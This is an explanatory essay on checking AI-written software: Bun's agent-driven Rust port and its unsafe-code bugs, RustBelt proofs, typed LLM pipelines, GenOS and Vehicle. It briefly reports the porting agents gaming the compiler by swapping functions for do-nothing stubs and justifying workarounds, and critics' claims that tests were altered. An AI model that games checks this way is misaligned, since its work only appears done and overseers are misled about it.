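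After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two reviewers looked for reasons it was wrong, and another agent applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning. Sumner ran about 50 such workflows over the 11 days, with up to 64 agents working at once.

One bug the reviewers caught involved libuv, a C library that Bun uses on Windows. The Rust code called libuv to close a connection, which libuv does a little later. Before then, Rust freed the connection's memory at the end of the block, as its rules require. libuv would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The code compiled because Rust's compiler can't check what a C library does with a pointer.

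After the agents had sorted the files into about 100 separately compiled parts, the compiler reported some 16,000 errors, which the agents treated as a list of tasks. At first they removed many errors by replacing functions with stubs, which have the right types but do nothing. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he reports that both habits stopped within hours.

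The last stage was to pass Bun's tests, which are written in TypeScript and so could run against either version. On one Linux system there are 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the translation on 14 May, once the tests passed on all six platforms. At Anthropic's public prices, the model's work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

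### What the tests missed

By July, users and developers had found 19 *regressions*, things that worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. Sumner reports that the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, as in this simplified example:

```
// Zig
assert(insertStale(file) == index);

// Rust
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == index);
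```

Both lines add a file to a list and check its position. In Zig, every build adds the file, because `assert` is an ordinary function and the program computes its argument before calling it. In Rust, the compiler removes `debug_assert!` and everything inside it from the version that users get, so that version never adds the file. Both lines are well typed, and the Rust line worked in the developers' test builds.

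Rust limited the damage from another regression. The agents left a placeholder in the code that stores file names, which lowered the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272. Large projects reached the new limit and triggered an old counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig version. Rust checks each array access at run time, so Bun stopped with an error. The Zig version on macOS and Linux had no such checks, so the same error could have overwritten other data.

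In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun's team, but his objection is a good one, because the tests show only that the two versions agree on the cases somebody thought to test. Sumner's partial answer is that he compared much of the code side by side himself and checked that the reviewing agents caught real differences. He doesn't claim to have read all of it, and michaellady found no human approval on the merged change.

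Heise's *AI Porting* reports that critics also accused the team of changing tests to make the Rust version pass. Sumner reports that no tests were skipped or deleted, but this does not rule out changed tests. At least one kind of change had a harmless reason. A test expected an error on data nested 25,000 levels deep, but the Rust version uses less memory per level, so it read the data successfully. Running both versions on many new inputs and comparing the results would have been a stronger check, but according to michaellady, the agents' workflow had no such step.

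Outside users give some evidence that the port works. Prisma, a database company, ran it in production and found that Rust's rules prevented a class of clean-up mistakes, but warned that the unsafe code still needed auditing. Willison (2026) confirmed that his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, contained a preview of the new version. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the public release on 20 August.

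### What `unsafe` permits

According to the Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild*, only an `unsafe` block permits operations such as following a raw pointer, changing a global variable, and calling functions marked unsafe. A *raw pointer* is a plain memory address with no lifetime. The compiler still checks ordinary references inside the block, but the programmer has to ensure that the extra operations are valid.

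A day after the merge, somebody reported a fault in `PathString`, a type that Bun uses for file paths. Reduced to its essentials, the type looks like this:

```
struct PathString { ptr: *const u8, len: usize }

impl PathString {
  fn init(text: &[u8]) -> PathString {
    PathString { ptr: text.as_ptr(), len: text.len() }
  }
  fn slice(&self) -> &[u8] {
    unsafe { core::slice::from_raw_parts(self.ptr, self.len) }
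  }
}
```

`init` receives a reference to some bytes and keeps only their address and length, so the lifetime is lost. `slice` turns the address back into a reference. Now a different part of the program, with no unsafe code in it, can do this:

```
let text = Box::new(*b"notes.txt");
let path = PathString::init(&*text);
drop(text);
println!("{:?}", path.slice());
```

This is the same mistake as in the first example. The compiler accepts it because the type of `slice` implies that the bytes remain valid as long as `path` exists, but they are no longer valid after the third line. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes the original report, which used the same sequence of steps.

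The freed memory may now hold part of another value, such as a password, which the program would print. If the reference allowed writing, the program could overwrite that value with bytes that don't fit its type. Later code that uses the value could then fail, even though the compiler checked that code correctly, because the check is valid only if every value matches its type.

The Rust project calls code *sound* if no safe code can make it cause undefined behaviour, even in combination with other sound code. This guarantee is compositional, but `PathString` is unsound. Rust's tool Miri runs a program and reports undefined behaviour when it occurs, but can't establish soundness because it checks only the runs somebody tries. Miri would find the fault in `PathString` only if a test freed the text too early.

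The proposed fix marks `init` as unsafe, according to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a summary of the discussion. Callers must then write an `unsafe` block and make sure that the text outlives the path, a precondition that no tool checks. The blog post *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* reports that a bot wrote the fix and Claude reviewed it.

To trust an unsafe block, one has to check all the code that can change the data it relies on, which is usually the whole module. For example, a method next to `slice` that increased `len` by one would make `slice` read past the end of the text, even if the method itself contained no `unsafe` code. The Rust Foundation argues that unsafe blocks make errors easier to trace because they mark the code that probably caused them, but this is true only up to a point, since the mistake can be in safe code elsewhere in the module.

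### How much of Bun is unsafe

Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI also generated, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks on 21 May. It estimates that about 9,300 could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay unsafe. It gives first priority to fixing safe functions that, like `slice`, can cause undefined behaviour. A user's search, reposted in *AI and Rust triggers*, found 10,428 lines that open an unsafe block. In July, Sumner put unsafe code at about 27,000 of 780,000 lines, or roughly 4%, and said that 78% of the blocks are a single line, such as a call into a C library. None of these counts covers the version released in August, and no independent audit of the blocks appears to be public.

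The blog post *slopcoding at 90k github stars* compares Bun with Deno, another JavaScript runtime written in Rust, and finds about twice as many unsafe blocks per line in Bun. The comparison is less informative than it looks because Deno keeps its connection to the JavaScript engine in a separate project and has much of its own code in TypeScript, as noted in Bun's audit.

The counts also don't show how many blocks are wrong. The closest thing to a measurement concerns `&mut` references, which allow changes to the data they refer to. Rust's compiler assumes that nothing else can access the data while such a reference is in use, so it may keep a copy of a value instead of reading it again. Suppose a function holds a `&mut` reference to a connection and runs JavaScript that closes the same connection through a raw pointer. The function may then continue to use a value copied before the connection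 closed. Zig's compiler doesn't make this assumption about ordinary pointers, so a faithful translation can introduce an error that the original didn't have.

Bun's agents searched for this pattern before the merge. According to michaellady, they found 277 suspicious places and confirmed 23 in which the compiled machine code was wrong. The merged version included fixes for 22 of these, but not for one in the networking code. The team also changed the program that generates functions for JavaScript to call, so that by default these functions receive a shared reference and keep mutable data in `Cell` or a similar type.

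### How RustBelt proves a library type

The standard library type `Cell` contains unsafe code. Its contents can change through a shared reference, which Rust's ordinary rules forbid. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) proves that such types are still safe to use. The proof uses semantic typing, in which a type is a condition on how code behaves.

RustBelt gives each type two conditions. One defines what it means to own a value of the type, and the other defines what it means to share one through a reference for some lifetime. For an integer, sharing means that the memory holds a fixed number that everyone may read. The author of a library can choose a different condition for a new type, but then has to prove that every public function respects it. For `Cell<T>`, a cell that holds a value of type T, the conditions are roughly these:

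- To own a `Cell<T>` is to own a T.
- To share a `Cell<T>` for a lifetime is to have permission, on one thread, to open the cell during that lifetime. Whoever opens it finds a T inside, has sole access to it, and must leave a T there before closing it.

The method `replace` puts a new value into the cell and returns the old one. Its type is

```
fn replace(&self, new: T) -> T
```

The proof follows the body of the method:

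1. The parameter types state what the method may assume, which is that `self` is a shared `Cell<T>` and that it owns `new`, a T.
2. It opens the cell and finds a value `old`, also a T.
3. It takes out `old` and writes `new` in its place.
4. It closes the cell, which the condition allows because the cell contains a T again.
5. It returns `old`. The return type requires an owned T, and `old` is one.

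Step 2 is valid only if no other code has the cell open. Other threads can't have it open, because Rust's types keep references to a `Cell` on a single thread. Code on the same thread can't either, because `replace` runs no outside code between steps 2 and 4. Several of Bun's older crashes happened when outside code, in this case JavaScript, ran in the middle of an operation and changed the data that the operation was using.

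If someone adds a method `get_ref` that returns a reference to the contents, the proof fails at the end, because the method has to close the cell but its result needs access to the contents afterwards. This is a real bug, since a caller could keep the reference, call `replace`, free the old value, and then read the freed value through the reference.

`PathString` fails in a similar way. For `slice` to be provable, the condition for owning a `PathString` must require that its bytes stay readable for as long as it exists. But `init` can't establish that, since its argument may be a reference with a shorter lifetime. Weakening the condition enough to prove `init` makes `slice` unprovable. If the type includes the lifetime, as `PathString<'a>`, the condition can instead require that the bytes stay readable during `'a`, and both functions are provable. The compiler would then reject the program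 that frees `text` too early.

RustBelt also proves that every typing rule of its core language agrees with these conditions, as Timany and colleagues do for a smaller language. A program made of checked safe code and proven libraries therefore has no undefined behaviour.

Jung and colleagues carried out such proofs for `Cell` and several other standard types in Rocq, which was then called Coq. While working on `Mutex`, a lock that protects data shared between threads, Jung found that the standard library wrongly let threads share one of its objects. Rust's own developers had written that code, so people make errors of this kind as well as agents. But the proofs are about a simplified version of Rust that lacks the assumption about `&mut` references that caused the 23 errors in Bun, so a RustBelt proof would not have found them.

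### Who proves the agents' code

Nobody has yet supplied such proofs for Bun. Two days after the merge, michaellady found none of four common Rust verification tools among Bun's dependencies. Sumner lists other checks, including 11 rounds of security review by Claude, Miri for a growing part of the code, and continuous *fuzzing*, which runs the parsers on huge numbers of generated inputs. These checks can find bugs but can't show that none remain. In one security review after the merge, the team had to drop three faulty automatic fixes, one of which had introduced a new use-after-free.

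In other projects, people and language models have begun to write proofs about Rust code. Since late 2024, Amazon Web Services and the Rust Foundation have run a public effort to verify the standard library, including its unsafe code, with a range of tools. Some of these tools check only runs up to a certain size, which gives a weaker guarantee than RustBelt's. *AutoVerus* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write proofs for Verus, the Rust verifier in the vericoding benchmark. It solves most of the 150 tasks in its own test set, but these are small programs, not pointer-heavy libraries. *RefinedRust* (Gäher, Sammler and colleagues, 2024) is closer to what Bun would need because it partly automates Rocq proofs about unsafe code. Its main example is a version of Rust's growable array. None of these projects has tried to verify a large body of unsafe code written by agents.

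A model might be able to write such proofs, since Claude Opus 4.7 has already written nearly two thousand lines for other work that passed Rocq's checks. Automatic proof is more attractive than human review because Bun's code changes so quickly. Piirainen counted 15,800 commits by Bun's main bot in one month, compared with 790 by Sumner, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. But every change to a module with unsafe code could require a new proof. Much of Bun's unsafe code also calls C and C++ libraries, including the JavaScript engine. A proof would have to assume how those libraries behave, and the error with libuv came from such an assumption.

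Proving memory safety has a large advantage over verifying the Dafny programs, because nobody has to write a specification for each program. The final statement is always that the program has no undefined behaviour, and a person needs to check the formal definition of undefined behaviour only once. An agent could choose the conditions for types like `PathString` itself, just as a model can write the inner contracts of a Dafny program. The proof would still not cover the file that was never added to the list.

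## Pipelines of language models with typed interfaces

Bun and the Dafny programs were fully written before anyone ran them. A program can also call language models while it runs and pass the output of one to the next. In *Type-Compliant Adaptation Cascades*, Lin, Peng and colleagues (2026) build such pipelines at Google from several language models and ordinary code. They assign a type to everything that passes between the steps and train the steps together. They call such a pipeline a TAC.

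### Types on the links

One of their pipelines answers school maths questions. Suppose a server room starts with nine computers and gains five a day for four days.

| Step | Done by | Output type | Output in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | model | `Rationale`, a list of strings | "Five a day for four days is 20", … |
| 2 | code | question and rationale together | both texts in one record |
| 3 | model | `Expression` | 9 + 5 × 4 |
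| 4 | code | `Answer` | 29 |

The type `Expression`, slightly simplified, is:

```
class Expression:
  operator: '+', '-', '*' or '/'
  left:     int or Expression
  right:    int or Expression
```

Language models read and write text, so two functions convert between text and typed objects at each link. `parse` takes a text and a type and returns either an object of that type or an error. `canon` turns an object into one fixed text, from which `parse` recovers the same object. The model in step 3 has to write something like `Expression('+', 9, Expression('*', 5, 4))`, and its prompt includes the definition of the class. If it writes "nine plus twenty", `parse` returns an error.

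### Outputs that do not parse

After an error, the software discards the output and draws another from the same model with the same input, up to a fixed number of attempts. If no output parses, the run fails. A model whose outputs parse half the time would fail ten attempts in a row on about one in a thousand inputs.

Within a step, redrawing whole outputs avoids the distortion that masking causes in type-constrained decoding. A similar distortion can still arise between steps, because if step 1 writes a rationale that seldom leads to a valid expression, the software keeps the rationale and redraws only the expression.

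In a finished run, every link holds a value of its type, so step 4 never receives malformed text. This guarantee is compositional, since joining two pipelines at a link of the same type gives a pipeline with the same guarantee. It depends on `parse` being correct and on each piece of ordinary code returning a value of its declared type. The second condition can fail even here, because `Expression('/', 5, 0)` is a valid expression with no value.

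### Training the steps together

All model steps share the same base model, and each step has its own *adaptor*, a small set of extra weights. For Gemma 2 27B, an adaptor has about 1.4 million parameters. Training changes only the adaptors.

The training data contain questions and answers but no rationales or expressions, so the software has to find good ones itself. Lin and colleagues alternate between two stages:

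1. The software runs the pipeline on each question and keeps the run if the answer is right. Otherwise, it shows the question and the right answer to the base model without adaptors and has it write intermediate steps that lead there. It keeps those steps if they end in the right answer.
2. It adjusts each adaptor so that the outputs of its step in the kept runs become more probable.

The logarithm of a run's probability is a sum with one term per step, so the software can update the adaptors in parallel. The steps still influence one another, because a rationale enters the training data only if the later steps reached the right answer from it.

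Invalid outputs complicate the mathematics. Let Z be the probability that every step produces a valid output at the first attempt. If the two model steps succeed 90% and 95% of the time, Z is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The probability of a particular valid run is then Z times its probability among valid runs, which gives

log(probability of the run) = log(its probability among valid runs) + log Z

Training raises the left side, so it rewards both good runs and valid formats. Standard training would raise only the first term on the right, but isolating that term requires the gradient of log Z (how log Z changes with the weights), which takes too much computation. Lin and colleagues prove that the extra gradient is at most 2G(1 − Z), or 0.01G at Z = 0.995, where G limits how fast a run's log-probability can change. They also prove that the two goals have the same best solution if that solution is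 unique and never produces an invalid output. These theorems justify the training objective but don't guarantee that training reaches the best solution or that the answers are right.

### What the experiments found

The tasks were MGSM (school maths, here in nine languages), a version of MGSM that requires an arithmetic expression as the answer, FinQA (questions about financial reports) and MuSR (puzzles such as murder mysteries). Each task had 100 training examples, or 100 per language for MGSM. The main baseline was DSPy, a framework that searches for better prompts and, in these experiments, did not change the model's weights. The table shows the share of correct answers.

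| Task | Model | DSPy | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | Gemma 7B | 1.6% | 27.3% |
| MGSM | Gemma 2 27B | 81.9% | 82.2% |
| MGSM with expressions | Gemma 2 27B | 57.1% | 75.9% |
| FinQA | Gemma 7B | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| FinQA | Gemma 2 27B | 12.7% | 34.0% |
| FinQA | Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 24.7% |
| MuSR | Gemma 7B | 36.5% | 62.6% |
| MuSR | Gemma 2 27B | 51.5% | 65.0% |
| MuSR | Qwen3 8B | 61.5% | 63.7% |

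(Elsewhere the paper gives 36.0% for FinQA with Gemma 2 27B, and 41.7% for a variant in which a trained network proposes the intermediate steps.)

The comparison with DSPy doesn't isolate the effect of training, because a TAC both trains weights and combines 32 samples for each answer. On MGSM with expressions, the TAC pipeline scored 69.5% before any training, so 12.4 of its 18.8 points over DSPy came from something other than training. On FinQA, the untrained pipeline scored only 13.0%, about the same as DSPy, so training accounts for nearly the whole gain. Extra samples don't explain the FinQA gain, since DSPy reached at most 14.3% with up to 500 samples per question.

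Comparison with STaR is a better test of the types. STaR is an older method that also trains a model on its own successful reasoning, but it has no typed steps. On MGSM with Gemma 2 27B, STaR scored 76.9%, a typed pipeline with one model step scored 80.4%, and one with two model steps scored 82.2%, so types seem to add a few points on this model. The gap was wider with the weaker Gemma 7B, where STaR scored 10.5% and the two-step pipeline scored 27.3%.

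### A valid record with the wrong date

Gemma 7B learned the required format quickly, but its answers were right only 27.3% of the time. On the MGSM training data, the share of its outputs that failed to parse fell from 83.0% after the first pass through the data to 0.4% after the fourth. By the ninth pass, Lin and colleagues estimated Z at about 99.5% for the languages still in training.

The types can't catch the remaining errors. Suppose a clinic receives the message "Ms Okafor's appointment on 3 May has moved to 5 May", and a model summarises it in this type:

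```
class Notice:
  patient:  str
  new_date: date
```

The model returns `Notice("Okafor", 3 May)`. `parse` accepts the record, and the next step, which is ordinary code, books a room for 3 May. Every link holds a value of the right type, but the booking is wrong. `parse` receives only the model's output and the type, so it can't compare the date with the message. A stricter type could require a weekday or a date in the future, but the wrong date could satisfy both conditions.

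`parse` can run any computation, including a call to another model. Lin and colleagues mention a type whose values are dialogues that another model judges coherent. Similarly, the record could include the original message, and a second model could judge whether the summary agrees with it. The type would then guarantee only that the second model had accepted the record, so that model would become part of the trusted base.

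Newer models make such errors too. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a JSON schema. GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the reference. The second figure is somewhat harsh, since "United States" counts as wrong where the reference has "American", and the models ran with reasoning off or at its minimum. The company behind the benchmark also ranks its own model in it. Enforcing a schema can reduce accuracy. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) tested two ways of producing tool calls with small models. Both gave valid records every time, but the one that enforced a schema was 43.5 percentage points less accurate.

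### GenOS and its defects

Since types can't rule out wrong content, the remaining option is to limit how often it occurs. Priami (2026), in *GenOS*, does this for a related problem in workflows that generate code. He asks when one prompt, model or tool can replace another without changing what the workflow does in the end. His theory has four main definitions:

- A *kernel* K is a step that assigns to each input x a probability distribution K(x) over outputs.
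- An *equivalence* at each link determines which values count as the same. For example, two sorting programs may count as the same if they always return the same lists. Someone who also cares whether a program changes its input needs a finer equivalence.
- The *distance* between two distributions μ and ν is d(μ, ν) = ½ Σ |μ(E) − ν(E)|, summed over the classes E of equivalent values.
- The *defect* of a kernel, def(K), is the largest distance between K(x) and K(x′) for any two equivalent inputs x and x′.

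For example, suppose two prompts ask for a sorted copy of a list in different words, and a model responds with these (invented) probabilities:

| Class of program | Prompt A | Prompt B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| returns a correct copy | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| sorts, but changes the original | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| returns a wrong order | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The distance is half of 0.06, or 0.03, so the defect of this step is at least 0.03. Another pair of equivalent prompts might give a larger distance.

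The composition theorem covers a chain of steps K₁, …, Kₙ that runs on two different starting distributions:

final distance ≤ starting distance + def(K₁) + … + def(Kₙ)

The proof bounds the distance between the two runs one step at a time. If their inputs to a step are at distance d, the inputs can be paired so that the two in a pair are equivalent except with probability d. Equivalent pairs add at most def(K) to the distance between the outputs, and the other pairs add at most d. After ten steps with defects of at most 0.01 each, the outputs for two equivalent wordings of a prompt are therefore at distance at most 0.10. If the workflow accepts a program 80% of the time with one wording, it accepts it between 70% and 90% of the time with any equivalent wording.

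A model that returned the same wrong program for every prompt would have a defect of zero, so a defect is not the probability of a mistake. For correctness, Priami relies on a sound checker that every program must pass before the workflow releases it, as with Dafny or proof-carrying code.

GenOS is a theory with a small worked example, and Priami hasn't tested it on a language model. He wrote six sorting programs, ran them on all 121 lists of up to four numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, and chose the probabilities of the steps himself. When a prompt had a 5% chance of being read as a request to change the original list, the distance shrank from 0.05 for the interpreted request to 0.0275 for the programs and 0.005 for the checker's verdicts, as the theory allows. Another 20,000 trials with random kernels and distributions found no violation of the theory. The theorems already imply this result, so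 the trials mainly test his code. He also describes how to run the experiment with real models.

### Ten steps that each fail 1% of the time

Failure probabilities can be added in the same way. *A program logic for union bounds* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016) extends the triples {P} S {Q} with a failure probability β. The extended triple means that if S starts in any state where P holds, Q fails to hold afterwards with probability at most β. If S₁ leads from P to R with failure probability β₁, and S₂ leads from R to Q with failure probability β₂, then the sequence S₁; S₂ leads from P to Q with failure probability at most β₁ + β₂. This is because the sequence can fail to establish Q only if S₁ fails to establish R or S₂ fails from a state where R holds.

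For ten steps with failure probabilities of at most 0.01, the sum is 10 × 0.01 = 0.10. If the steps fail independently, the chain fails with probability at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096. The addition is valid however the failures are related, and the relation can matter a great deal. If each step fails on exactly 1% of the runs, the possibilities include:

| How the failures coincide | Runs in which at least one step fails |
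|---|---|
| never in the same run | 10% |
| independently | 9.6% |
| always in the same runs | 1% |

Steps that use the same model are likely to fail together. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested pairs of agents in which one hands its work to the other. When both were copies of Mistral Small 24B, both failed in 90.0% of the missions in which at least one failed. Each copy failed in about 39% of all missions, which implies that both failed in about 37%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed in about 15%. In a chain this is harmless, because it concentrates the failures in fewer runs, but it is a problem when the second copy is supposed to be a back-up for the first.

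The sum of the steps' failure rates is a useful bound only when the steps are very reliable. For ten steps that each fail 10% of the time, the sum is 100%, which places no limit on how often the pipeline fails.

### Bounds estimated from samples

Barthe and colleagues require each bound to hold for every input that satisfies the precondition. Their rule can therefore combine steps without depending on how each one works, because the bound holds whichever of those inputs the earlier steps produce. For some networks, a checker can prove a bound over a range of inputs. For a language model that summarises text, the bound is usually an average over test examples, which can change when the inputs change.

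Suppose a step that extracts dates from summaries fails on 1% of human-written summaries in testing. In the pipeline, a model writes the summaries, and 20% of them say "next Tuesday" instead of giving a date. If the step fails on 30% of those and still on 1% of the rest, its failure rate in the pipeline is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.068, nearly seven times the tested rate. Type checking the link doesn't detect the change, because both kinds of summary are strings. Replacing the summarising model could change the rate again, even though the date step stays the same. For this reason, Bhardwaj and colleagues limit each of their reliability bounds to the task mix, model versions and agent arrangement on which they measured it.

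GenOS has the same difficulty. Its defect is a maximum over all equivalent inputs, so the composition theorem holds whatever the earlier steps produce. But Priami proposes to estimate the defect by calling the model repeatedly on selected prompt pairs, and his sampling theorem covers only those pairs. The distance for an untested pair could be much larger. The estimates also require many calls. His formula gives about 194,000 per prompt for two output classes, 100 prompt pairs, an error of at most 0.01 and 95% confidence.

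Another approach is to run the whole pipeline and record how often each step fails on the inputs it actually receives. The sum of those rates is a safe upper limit on the pipeline's failure rate, as long as the pipeline and its tasks stay the same. If none of the ten steps fails in 528 runs, we can be 95% confident that all ten failure rates are below 1%, which limits the pipeline's failure rate to 10%. But the same runs also test the whole pipeline directly, and they limit its failure rate to about 0.6% at the same confidence. After that many full runs, the rates of the separate steps are mainly useful for finding which step to repair.

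## Vehicle, a typed specification language for neural networks inside programs

A failure rate estimated from sample runs may no longer apply once the inputs change. For a small network with a precisely stated task, a solver can instead prove that a condition holds for every input in a range. But that condition covers only the network's numerical inputs and outputs, and people usually care about the program around it, for example whether a car stays on the road. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) present a specification language that links proofs about the network to proofs about the whole program. They use it to prove that a car controlled by a neural network stays on the road in a simple mathematical model.

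### Three lemmas

An ordinary program s may need a function h, such as a controller, and use a trained network f to supply it. The network takes and returns lists of numbers without units, so the program also needs an *embedding* e, which converts meaningful values, such as distances in metres, into the network's inputs, and an *unembedding* u, which converts the network's outputs back. In place of h, the program runs e, then f, then u, written u ∘ f ∘ e.

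Daggitt and colleagues split the proof into three lemmas. Ψ is the desired property of the whole program, Φ is the property the program requires of h, and Ξ is a property of the network alone.

| Lemma | Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | for every h, Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h)) | the program is safe with any component that meets Φ |
| 2 | for every g, Ξ(g) implies Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e) | any network with Ξ meets Φ once the conversions are added |
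| 3 | Ξ(f) | the trained network has Ξ |

Lemmas 2 and 3 together imply Φ for the network with its conversions, and Lemma 1 then gives Ψ for the program. Φ has the same role as the contract of `Double` in Dafny, because the proof of Lemma 1 uses nothing else about the component. Retraining the network requires reproving only Lemma 3. The network itself is not divided this way, because Lemma 3 is about all its weights at once.

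### The embedding gap

Lemma 1 suits a proof assistant such as Agda, and Lemma 3 suits an automatic solver for neural networks, such as Marabou. Lemma 2 suits neither. The solvers can't handle discrete values or arbitrary code in e and u. In a proof assistant, a person would have to write out Ξ by hand, and Ξ may involve tens of thousands of unitless numbers. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for Lemma 2 the *embedding gap*.

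The usual workaround is to write the specification three times, for the training software, the solver and the proof assistant, and to check informally that the versions agree. A mismatch can easily go unnoticed. Suppose a network receives positions between −4 and 4 metres, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the car's proof must cover readings of up to 3.25 metres. Someone who writes the solver's version assuming positions between −5 and 5 metres will enter 0.825 as the upper limit, which is 2.6 metres on the network's actual scale. The solver's proof would then be correct but wouldn't cover readings between 2.6 and 3.25 metres.

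### What the controller has to do

In the example, a car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while a cross-wind pushes it sideways. Its position p is its distance from the middle, so the car is on the road when |p| ≤ 3. In each time step, the following happens:

- The wind speed w changes by a, with |a| ≤ 1.
- The position changes by v + w, where v is the car's own sideways velocity and w is the new wind speed.
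- The sensor gives a reading r = p + b, with an error |b| ≤ 0.25.
- The controller receives the new reading and the previous one and returns a number c, which the program adds to v.

Lemma 1 requires a condition on c that keeps the car on the road. One can find it by following three positions in a row, p₀, p₁ and p₂, where c is the controller's answer to the readings r₁ and r₀:

1. The first move gives p₁ − p₀ = v₀ + w₁.
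2. For the second move, the velocity is v₀ + c and the wind speed is w₁ + a₂. So p₂ = p₁ + (v₀ + w₁) + c + a₂, which by the first line equals 2p₁ − p₀ + c + a₂.
3. Each position is a reading minus its error. Replacing p₁ with r₁ − b₁ and p₀ with r₀ − b₀ gives p₂ = (c + 2r₁ − r₀) + (b₀ − 2b₁ + a₂).
4. The second bracket is at most 0.25 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.75 in size. The car therefore stays on the road if the first bracket is smaller than 3 − 1.75 = 1.25.

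While the car is on the road, no reading exceeds 3 + 0.25 = 3.25 in size. The condition Φ is therefore

|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25,

where x is the current reading and y the previous one. If the car starts in the middle with no sideways velocity and no wind, the first step moves it by at most 1. After that, any two positions on the road lead to a third, so the car never leaves it. Daggitt and colleagues prove this in Agda by induction over the list of wind shifts and sensor errors. The wind itself may grow without limit, to a speed of 100 after 100 steps, because the second line replaces velocity and wind together with the difference between two positions.

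The formula c = y − 2x makes the expression in Φ exactly zero, so the task doesn't need a network. Daggitt and colleagues call the scenario a toy, chosen because it fits in a paper, but it shows how Lemma 1 can cause false alarms. With this formula, the position never exceeds 1.75 and the readings never exceed 2. A network that follows the formula for readings up to 2 and gives arbitrary outputs beyond that would also keep the car on the road, but would fail Φ.

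### From metres to a solver query

A Vehicle user writes Φ once, in metres. The specification below is slightly shortened, and `x ! i` means entry i of the list x.

```
@network
controller : Tensor Rat [2] -> Tensor Rat [1]

normalise x = forall i . (x ! i + 4.0) / 8.0

safeInput x =
  -3.25 <= x ! current  <= 3.25 and
  -3.25 <= x ! previous <= 3.25

safeOutput x =
  let y = controller (normalise x) ! velocity in
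  -1.25 < y + 2 * x ! current - x ! previous < 1.25

@property
safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

`controller` has the type of a function that takes two fractions and returns one, so Vehicle's type checker can reject a specification that passes the network three readings or uses a second output. The type checker can't detect a swap of `current` and `previous` in the last line of `safeOutput`, since both are valid positions in the list. That mistake would show up in Agda, where the proof of Lemma 1 would need a condition that the specification no longer supplies.

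The compiler's job is to remove the metres. Let x₀ and x₁ be the network's inputs for the current and previous reading, and y₀ its output. `normalise` gives x₀ = (x + 4)/8, so x = 8x₀ − 4, and the previous reading is likewise 8x₁ − 4. The limits become

(−3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.09375 and (3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.90625,

and the expression in Φ becomes

y₀ + 2(8x₀ − 4) − (8x₁ − 4) = 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ − 4.

A solver looks for a violation, which means a value of at most −1.25 or at least 1.25. Adding 4 to both sides gives two queries, the same two that Daggitt and colleagues list as Vehicle's output:

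| | First query | Second query |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625 | the same |
| Violation | 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75 | −16x₀ + 8x₁ − y₀ ≤ −5.25 |

If Marabou shows that neither query has a solution for the trained network, the network meets Φ. Suppose instead that Marabou finds x₀ = 0.75, x₁ = 0.5 and y₀ = −2. Then 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ = 6, which is more than 5.25. Vehicle converts such a counterexample back to metres. In this one, the car's reading has gone from 0 to 2 in one step, and the network reduces its velocity by only 2. With the worst errors and wind shift, the next position would be 3.75 metres, which is off the road.

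### A loss, a query and an Agda proof

Networks often fail to learn such a condition from data alone, so Vehicle also uses the specification in training. It turns the property into a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network violates it. For the car, the loss for one pair of readings is roughly max(0, |z| − 1.25), where z is the expression in Φ. If z = 2, the loss is 0.75, and if z = 1, it is zero. Training draws pairs of readings from the permitted range and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Training doesn't guarantee that the network meets Φ, so the solver still has to check it.

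When the target is the Marabou solver, Vehicle accepts only specifications that Marabou can handle. It rejects a specification that multiplies two readings together, or one of the form "for every reading there is a wind shift such that…". The offending expression is hard to find in some specifications, which run to more than 300 lines. To locate it, the type checker checks the specification a second time, using different typing rules to work out which parts are linear.

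Vehicle exports the specification to Agda with the network as a *postulate*, a function that has a type but no definition. The proof of `safe` is a call to Vehicle, which looks up the solver's stored result. Agda may recheck the proof several times a minute, so running the solver each time would be too slow. Vehicle stores the result with a hash, a short fingerprint of the network's file. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches, and the Agda proof fails until the solver has checked the new weights.

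The finished proof depends on several links of different strength:

| Link | Support for it |
|---|---|
| from the specification to the solver queries | Daggitt and colleagues proved the translation sound in Agda |
| from the specification to the exported Agda code | no proof |
| from the solver to Agda | Agda accepts Vehicle's report of the result |
| from real numbers to the computer's arithmetic | no proof |
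| from the equations to an actual car | measurement and judgement |

The training loss is not in the trusted base, because a mistake in it would at worst produce a network that the solver rejects. Unlike the producer in proof-carrying code, the solver must be trusted, because it gives Agda no proof to check. Daggitt and colleagues are working on certificates that would remove the need to trust the solver.

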